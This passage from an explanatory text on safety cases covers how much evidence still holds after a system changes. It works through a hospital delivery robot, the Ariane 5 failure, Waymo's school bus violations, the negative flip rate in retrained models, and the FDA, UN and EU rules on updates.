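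Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed making them short and easy to understand, and calling them "risk cases" to remind their writers what to look for. He also wanted the people who operate the equipment to write more of them, instead of leaving this to outside consultants. The search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0 answers Leveson more directly, because it makes looking for faults part of the writers' job. Defenders can add that confirmation bias also affects other approaches. Boeing tested its assumption about pilots in the way most likely to confirm it, despite aviation's prescribed process.

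There is still little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. The best-known example is the British offshore oil industry, which had to adopt them after an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The industry also got a new regulator and new equipment in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the safety cases contributed. Leveson's complaint about the lack of evidence also applies to most other ways of approving complex systems.

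Independent review is probably the most important safeguard, and the UN rules could be weak on this point in countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supported much of the draft but warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". The 737 MAX supports this warning, because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Consumer Reports also asked how anyone would measure whether a car matches a competent and careful driver, and wanted companies to report the miles their systems drive.

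A reviewer can look for signs that a safety case is only paperwork, such as hazards that nobody has closed (as with the Nimrod), a register in which no assumption has ever failed, or defeaters that led to no change in the design. The delivery robot's case passes at least the last check, because recording the assumption that the patient stood still led its designers to halve the robot's speed near doorways.

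## After a change, how much of the old evidence still counts?

The delivery robot's safety case covers one version of the software on three named adult wards. It no longer covers what the robots do if the maker installs a new version or the hospital sends them to a fourth ward. Some of the old evidence still counts, such as the evidence on braking strength, because the brakes are as strong as before. But other evidence may rest on an assumption that the change has made false.

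### Kinds of change

Different changes threaten different evidence.

| Change | Example | Evidence most at risk | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software or weights | A retrained person detector | Detection tests and the injury record of the whole robot | Brake tests |
| New hardware | A camera with a wider lens | Detection tests, because the detector learned from the old camera's pictures | Measurements of how fast patients walk |
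| New place or season | A children's ward, or wet entrances in winter | The operational profile and everything that depends on it | Tests of single parts under controlled conditions |
| New users | Agency nurses who have never seen the robot | Drills and trials with staff | Stopping distances |
| Larger fleet | 500 robots instead of 10 | Evidence about anything the robots share, such as lifts, wireless networks and remote staff | The injury rate per hour, if the new sites resemble the old ones |

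Some changes happen without the maker's knowledge. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on another company's AI model, which that company may update without notice. A robot that takes its plans from such a model could behave differently from one day to the next, even if neither the hospital nor the maker has changed it.

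The strictest response is to accept only evidence from the same system in the same conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508 does this for operating experience. They find the rule too severe, because a small change rarely reduces reliability radically and the old record is still relevant, only less so. The main difficulty is working out how much less the old record should count.

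### Ariane 5's first flight

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked for years.

The software ran in the unit that measures the rocket's position and motion. It converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value never got that high, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast. The conversion failed in the backup unit, which ran the same software, and a fraction of a second later in the active unit. Both units shut down. The main computer then treated the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

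The engineers had protected four of seven similar conversions against values too large to convert. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because they believed that those values would stay small. The failed calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for a while after lift-off so that the ground crew could quickly restart a countdown interrupted late.

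The unit met its requirements, but those did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. Full-system tests used simulated output in place of the real unit, so they couldn't reveal the fault either. More successful Ariane 4 flights wouldn't have helped, since they all followed the old kind of trajectory. With a register entry such as "this value stays below 32,767, based on Ariane 4's trajectory", engineers would have known what to check when the trajectory changed.

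### Why retraining can break what used to work

An engineer who edits hand-written code can usually find the lines that depend on the edit. But retraining a neural network changes many weights at once, so the new network may fail in cases unrelated to the reason for retraining.

Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of such cases divided by all cases tested. Suppose the robot's old detector finds 950 of 1,000 patients in a set of test pictures, and the new one finds 970. The new one might have gained 35 patients and lost 15:

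950 + 35 − 15 = 970

The negative flip rate is then 1.5%. Some researchers divide by only the cases the old model got right, as in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026). In this example, that gives 15 ÷ 950, or 1.6%. A report that gives only the two totals includes neither figure. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates that have the same net effect on accuracy, although one breaks 1 of 10 cases and the other breaks 3.

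The rate alone doesn't show how dangerous the flips are. If 12 of the 15 patients the old detector found but the new one misses were lying on the floor, the new detector is worse for the people least able to get out of the way. Adding training data does not prevent negative flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes how training on a larger data set improves performance but also produces many of them. A team also can't check only the borderline cases. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that a model can get cases wrong that it previously got right with high confidence.

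A system's average safety can improve while one of its abilities gets worse. Waymo's rate of airbag crashes more than halved after the first 71.1 million miles, but during the later miles a software release made its cars start driving past stopped school buses.

### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why some of its cars did not stay stopped. The cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on. As with Ariane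 5, an existing component failed because its inputs changed.

On 22 September in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped school bus and past its stop arm, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the news and opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

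Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. After validation that it described as successful, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

On 5 November Waymo assured the school district in Austin, Texas, that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that they knew of 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo's assurance, including one in which a car drove on while a student was still in the road. The last of the 19 was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and some cars did not get the fix until the 17th, so these five do not prove that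 the fix failed. But Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports another violation on 1 December, when every car had the fix.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. It announced a recall on 5 December and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall's remedy was the November update, so it brought no new software. That same month, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise the signals (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

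On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also reports that five human drivers passed the same bus. Audacy reports a further violation on 25 March.

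In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March. Waymo reported no collisions from the original fault.

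### Validating a fix

Waymo's update corrected one cause of the school bus violations, but there were probably several. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone counted 19 violations. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. A fault in cars already yielding to a bus doesn't explain those cases. Austin's transport director made a similar observation to School Transportation News. The immediate cause of the January incident was a person's wrong answer.

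Waymo could verify the fix by testing whether a waiting car no longer moves on to clear the way. To validate the fix, it also had to check whether its whole service, including the remote staff, now kept cars from passing stopped buses for any reason.

It also takes time to show that a fix works. Austin's letter gives an average of 1.5 violations a week. By the rule of three, two school weeks without a violation would be enough to show at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth would take:

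3 ÷ 0.15 = 20 school weeks

Waymo called its fixes sufficient less than three weeks after it finished installing them, and after the violation of 1 December. By mid-January Austin had counted 24 violations, five more than its November total. The old rate would have produced about 7.5 on average over those roughly five school weeks, with a 24% chance of five or fewer. The early record was therefore only weak evidence that the update had helped. If Austin's cameras have recorded no violations since March, the evidence is much stronger, because there were about 20 school weeks between then and early November.

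Koopman thinks the episode collapses Waymo's safety argument, because most of its miles were driven on other versions of the software. That goes too far for crashes, which became rarer over the same period. But he is right that a long record with earlier versions does not show that the current one has kept every ability. He also compares 24 violations among about 200 Waymo cars with a rate of about 1% among human drivers, which exaggerates the difference because a taxi drives far more than a private car. His comparison of repeat violations is stronger. About 98% of the human drivers the district ticketed did not get a second ticket that semester, whereas Waymo's cars share their software and can all repeat the same mistake until the company corrects it.

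While a fix is uncertain, an operator can take the dangerous situation out of the operational design domain. Koopman wanted Waymo to do this for school buses, for example by avoiding bus stops when children use them. Waymo did something similar for two other faults in 2026. It tightened its weather limits after its software proved able to drive into floodwater, according to NHTSA, and restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in November Waymo announced another recall over closed freeway lanes.

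### Change impact analysis for the delivery robot

Change impact analysis means working out which claims and evidence a change affects and what the maker must retest. Suppose the delivery robot's maker has trained a new person detector that misses fewer patients but needs more computing time.

The team describes the change by listing the new weights, the new training pictures and any code that changed with them. "Improved detection" would be too vague for anyone to trace its effects. The team also tests the new detector on the robot's computer under full load and finds that the reaction time has risen from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

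**Trace it to the claims.** Near doorways, the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second. It now needs 37.5 centimetres and 1 second to stop, up from 27.5 centimetres and 0.8 seconds. If it still detects patients from 1.5 metres, the fastest a patient can approach without coming closer than 50 centimetres is:

(1.5 − 0.5 − 0.375) ÷ 1 = 0.6 metres per second

The safety case allows for patients who walk at 0.9 metres per second. The claim about distance therefore no longer holds with the more accurate detector. To restore it, the maker can slow the robot to 0.34 metres per second near doorways, or show that the new detector recognises patients from 1.8 metres away. The claim about emergency teams also needs to be reassessed, because a detector with more false alarms would leave more robots standing in corridors.

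**Sort the evidence.** The team decides what to do with each item in the safety case.

| Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brake tests on the hospital's flooring | Keep | The detector doesn't affect the brakes or the floor |
| Trials of whether 50 centimetres protects patients on walking frames | Keep | They concern the patients, though the team should check that the robot doesn't brake more abruptly |
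| Stopping calculation | Redo | The reaction time has changed |
| Detection tests in 20 doorways | Repeat | They tested the old detector |
| Counts of people whom both the camera and the laser scanner missed | Repeat | The new detector may miss different people |
| Drills in which staff move a stopped robot | Keep | Staff respond as before, but the team must count again how often robots stop |
| 4,800 pilot hours without an injury | Discard as an injury count for the new version | The new version hasn't worked any of those hours |

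The team can still use the pilot's recordings to compare the two detectors, reviewing every case where only the old one detected a person. This puts nobody at risk, but a recording can't show how a patient would have reacted to a robot that braked later.

**The maker can release the new version in stages.** If ten robots run it for 8 hours a day, they work 560 hours in a week. That gives a 95% chance of revealing any problem that occurs at least once every 190 hours, such as a common type of false alarm. It provides almost no evidence about injuries, so the maker must rely on the repeated tests for those.

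Before releasing an update, the team decides which events would make it restore the old version, such as contact with a person or a doubling of needless stops. It should rehearse the rollback, because the old software may not work with maps or settings introduced by the update. A rollback also brings back every fault that the update fixed.

### Carrying evidence from winter to summer

The pilot hours can count in part. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to do this with a form of conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that fits what the assessor can defend.

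In the paper's example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with the same software. The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident beforehand that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

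After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence in the claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios, also without a failure, raises it to about 0.899. The winter scenarios are worth an estimated 120 new summer ones.

These confidence figures are meant as lower limits, but they are too high. The following prior meets every condition they state and gives less.

| Prior probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
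|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |

A run of 200 clean summer scenarios has a probability of 98.0% at the lower summer rate and 81.9% at the higher one. With no winter record, the confidence is:

0.8 × 0.980 ÷ (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) = 0.827

A clean winter rules out the second row of the table. Weighting the other rows by their chance of 1,000 clean winter scenarios as well gives:

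0.621 ÷ (0.621 + 0.082 + 0.030) = 0.847

So the winter record adds 2 percentage points, not 5.5. Collecting the same gain in summer would take about 160 scenarios.

Most of the remaining doubt is the 0.082 assigned to the possibility that the car is perfect in winter but unsafe in summer. No winter record can reduce that doubt. With 200 summer scenarios, confidence never exceeds 0.86, and it starts to fall after about 2,200 winter scenarios. It falls because a very long run of winter scenarios without a failure is more likely with a car that never fails in winter than with one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios.

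The result depends heavily on the belief that summer is no worse. The same calculation with other levels of belief gives these figures.

| Confidence that summer is no worse | After 200 clean summer scenarios | After adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.827 | 0.922 |
| 90% | 0.827 | 0.847 |
| 80% | 0.827 | 0.765 |

At 80%, the clean winter lowers the worst-case confidence because it rules out a car that is bad in winter but fine in summer, which was one of the ways the summer claim could be true.

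Suppose the belief is false because low evening sun blinds the camera, and the car fails in 1 of every 200 summer scenarios. It still has a 37% chance of completing 200 of them without a failure. If it does, the assessor counts the clean winter record too and reports 85% confidence in a claim that is wrong by a factor of five. If the car had driven the extra 1,000 scenarios in summer instead, its chance of a clean record would have been 0.2%.

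Comparing 9% with 14% does little to prevent this error, because it counts only conditions that someone has already recognised as adverse. Salako and colleagues list better grounds for believing that a new system is no worse than the old one. One of the strongest is that the only change was the addition of an independent safety monitor, since the new system should then fail only where the old one did. A corrected fault is weaker support, because corrections sometimes introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues would limit confidence in a correction according to how often similar ones have made things worse. If 4 of a maker's last 40 updates made things worse, the maker can justify at most about 90% confidence that the next one won't.

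### How rules treat updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the agreed tests. Changes outside the plan may need a new application. Under such a system, the delivery robot's plan might allow retraining on pictures from new wards, provided that the reaction time stayed below 0.3 seconds and the detector got no worse at finding people on the floor. The plan wouldn't cover a new camera or a children's ward.

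UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, focuses on the process for updating vehicles. A manufacturer needs a certified software update management system, and before each update it must check whether the change affects anything an authority has approved. If so, it must go back to the authority. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software version or enter a safe state. In the United States, manufacturers generally need no federal permission for an update, but NHTSA can intervene afterwards, as it did with Waymo.

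Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the provider specified them in advance, which is similar to the FDA's approach. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

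The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more immediately relevant to a delivery robot. Its definition of "substantial modification" covers physical or digital changes that the manufacturer didn't plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a hospital that retrained its own robots could become legally responsible for their safety. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, can make manufacturers liable for harm that a missing safety update would have prevented.

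### Full re-approval or faster fixes

If every change required full re-approval, people would be injured while fixes waited for approval. Suppose the fleet of 500 delivery robots has a fault that injures 200 people a year. If approving the fix takes six months, 100 people are injured in that time. If the maker instead releases a fix after two weeks, with a 95% chance of removing the fault and a 5% chance of doubling the injury rate for the rest of the six months, the expected number of injuries over the six months is about 17.

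This comparison assumes that the robots keep working as before during the review. If the hospital can take them off the affected wards, a slow review makes more work for porters but doesn't cause broken hips. Such restrictions should need no approval, provided someone has checked that stopping the service is safe. The maker can then release corrections in stages under a pre-agreed plan, with an independent check of the results. There is little reason to skip the full review for a new ability or a new kind of ward, because nobody is hurt while the maker waits for permission.

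The tests in a pre-agreed plan cover only what somebody thought to include, and faster approval does not fix that. Such a plan would allow a better way of predicting other road users as a routine improvement. The plan would have stopped Waymo's August release only if one of the agreed tests had put a car in front of a stopped school bus and checked that the car stayed there.
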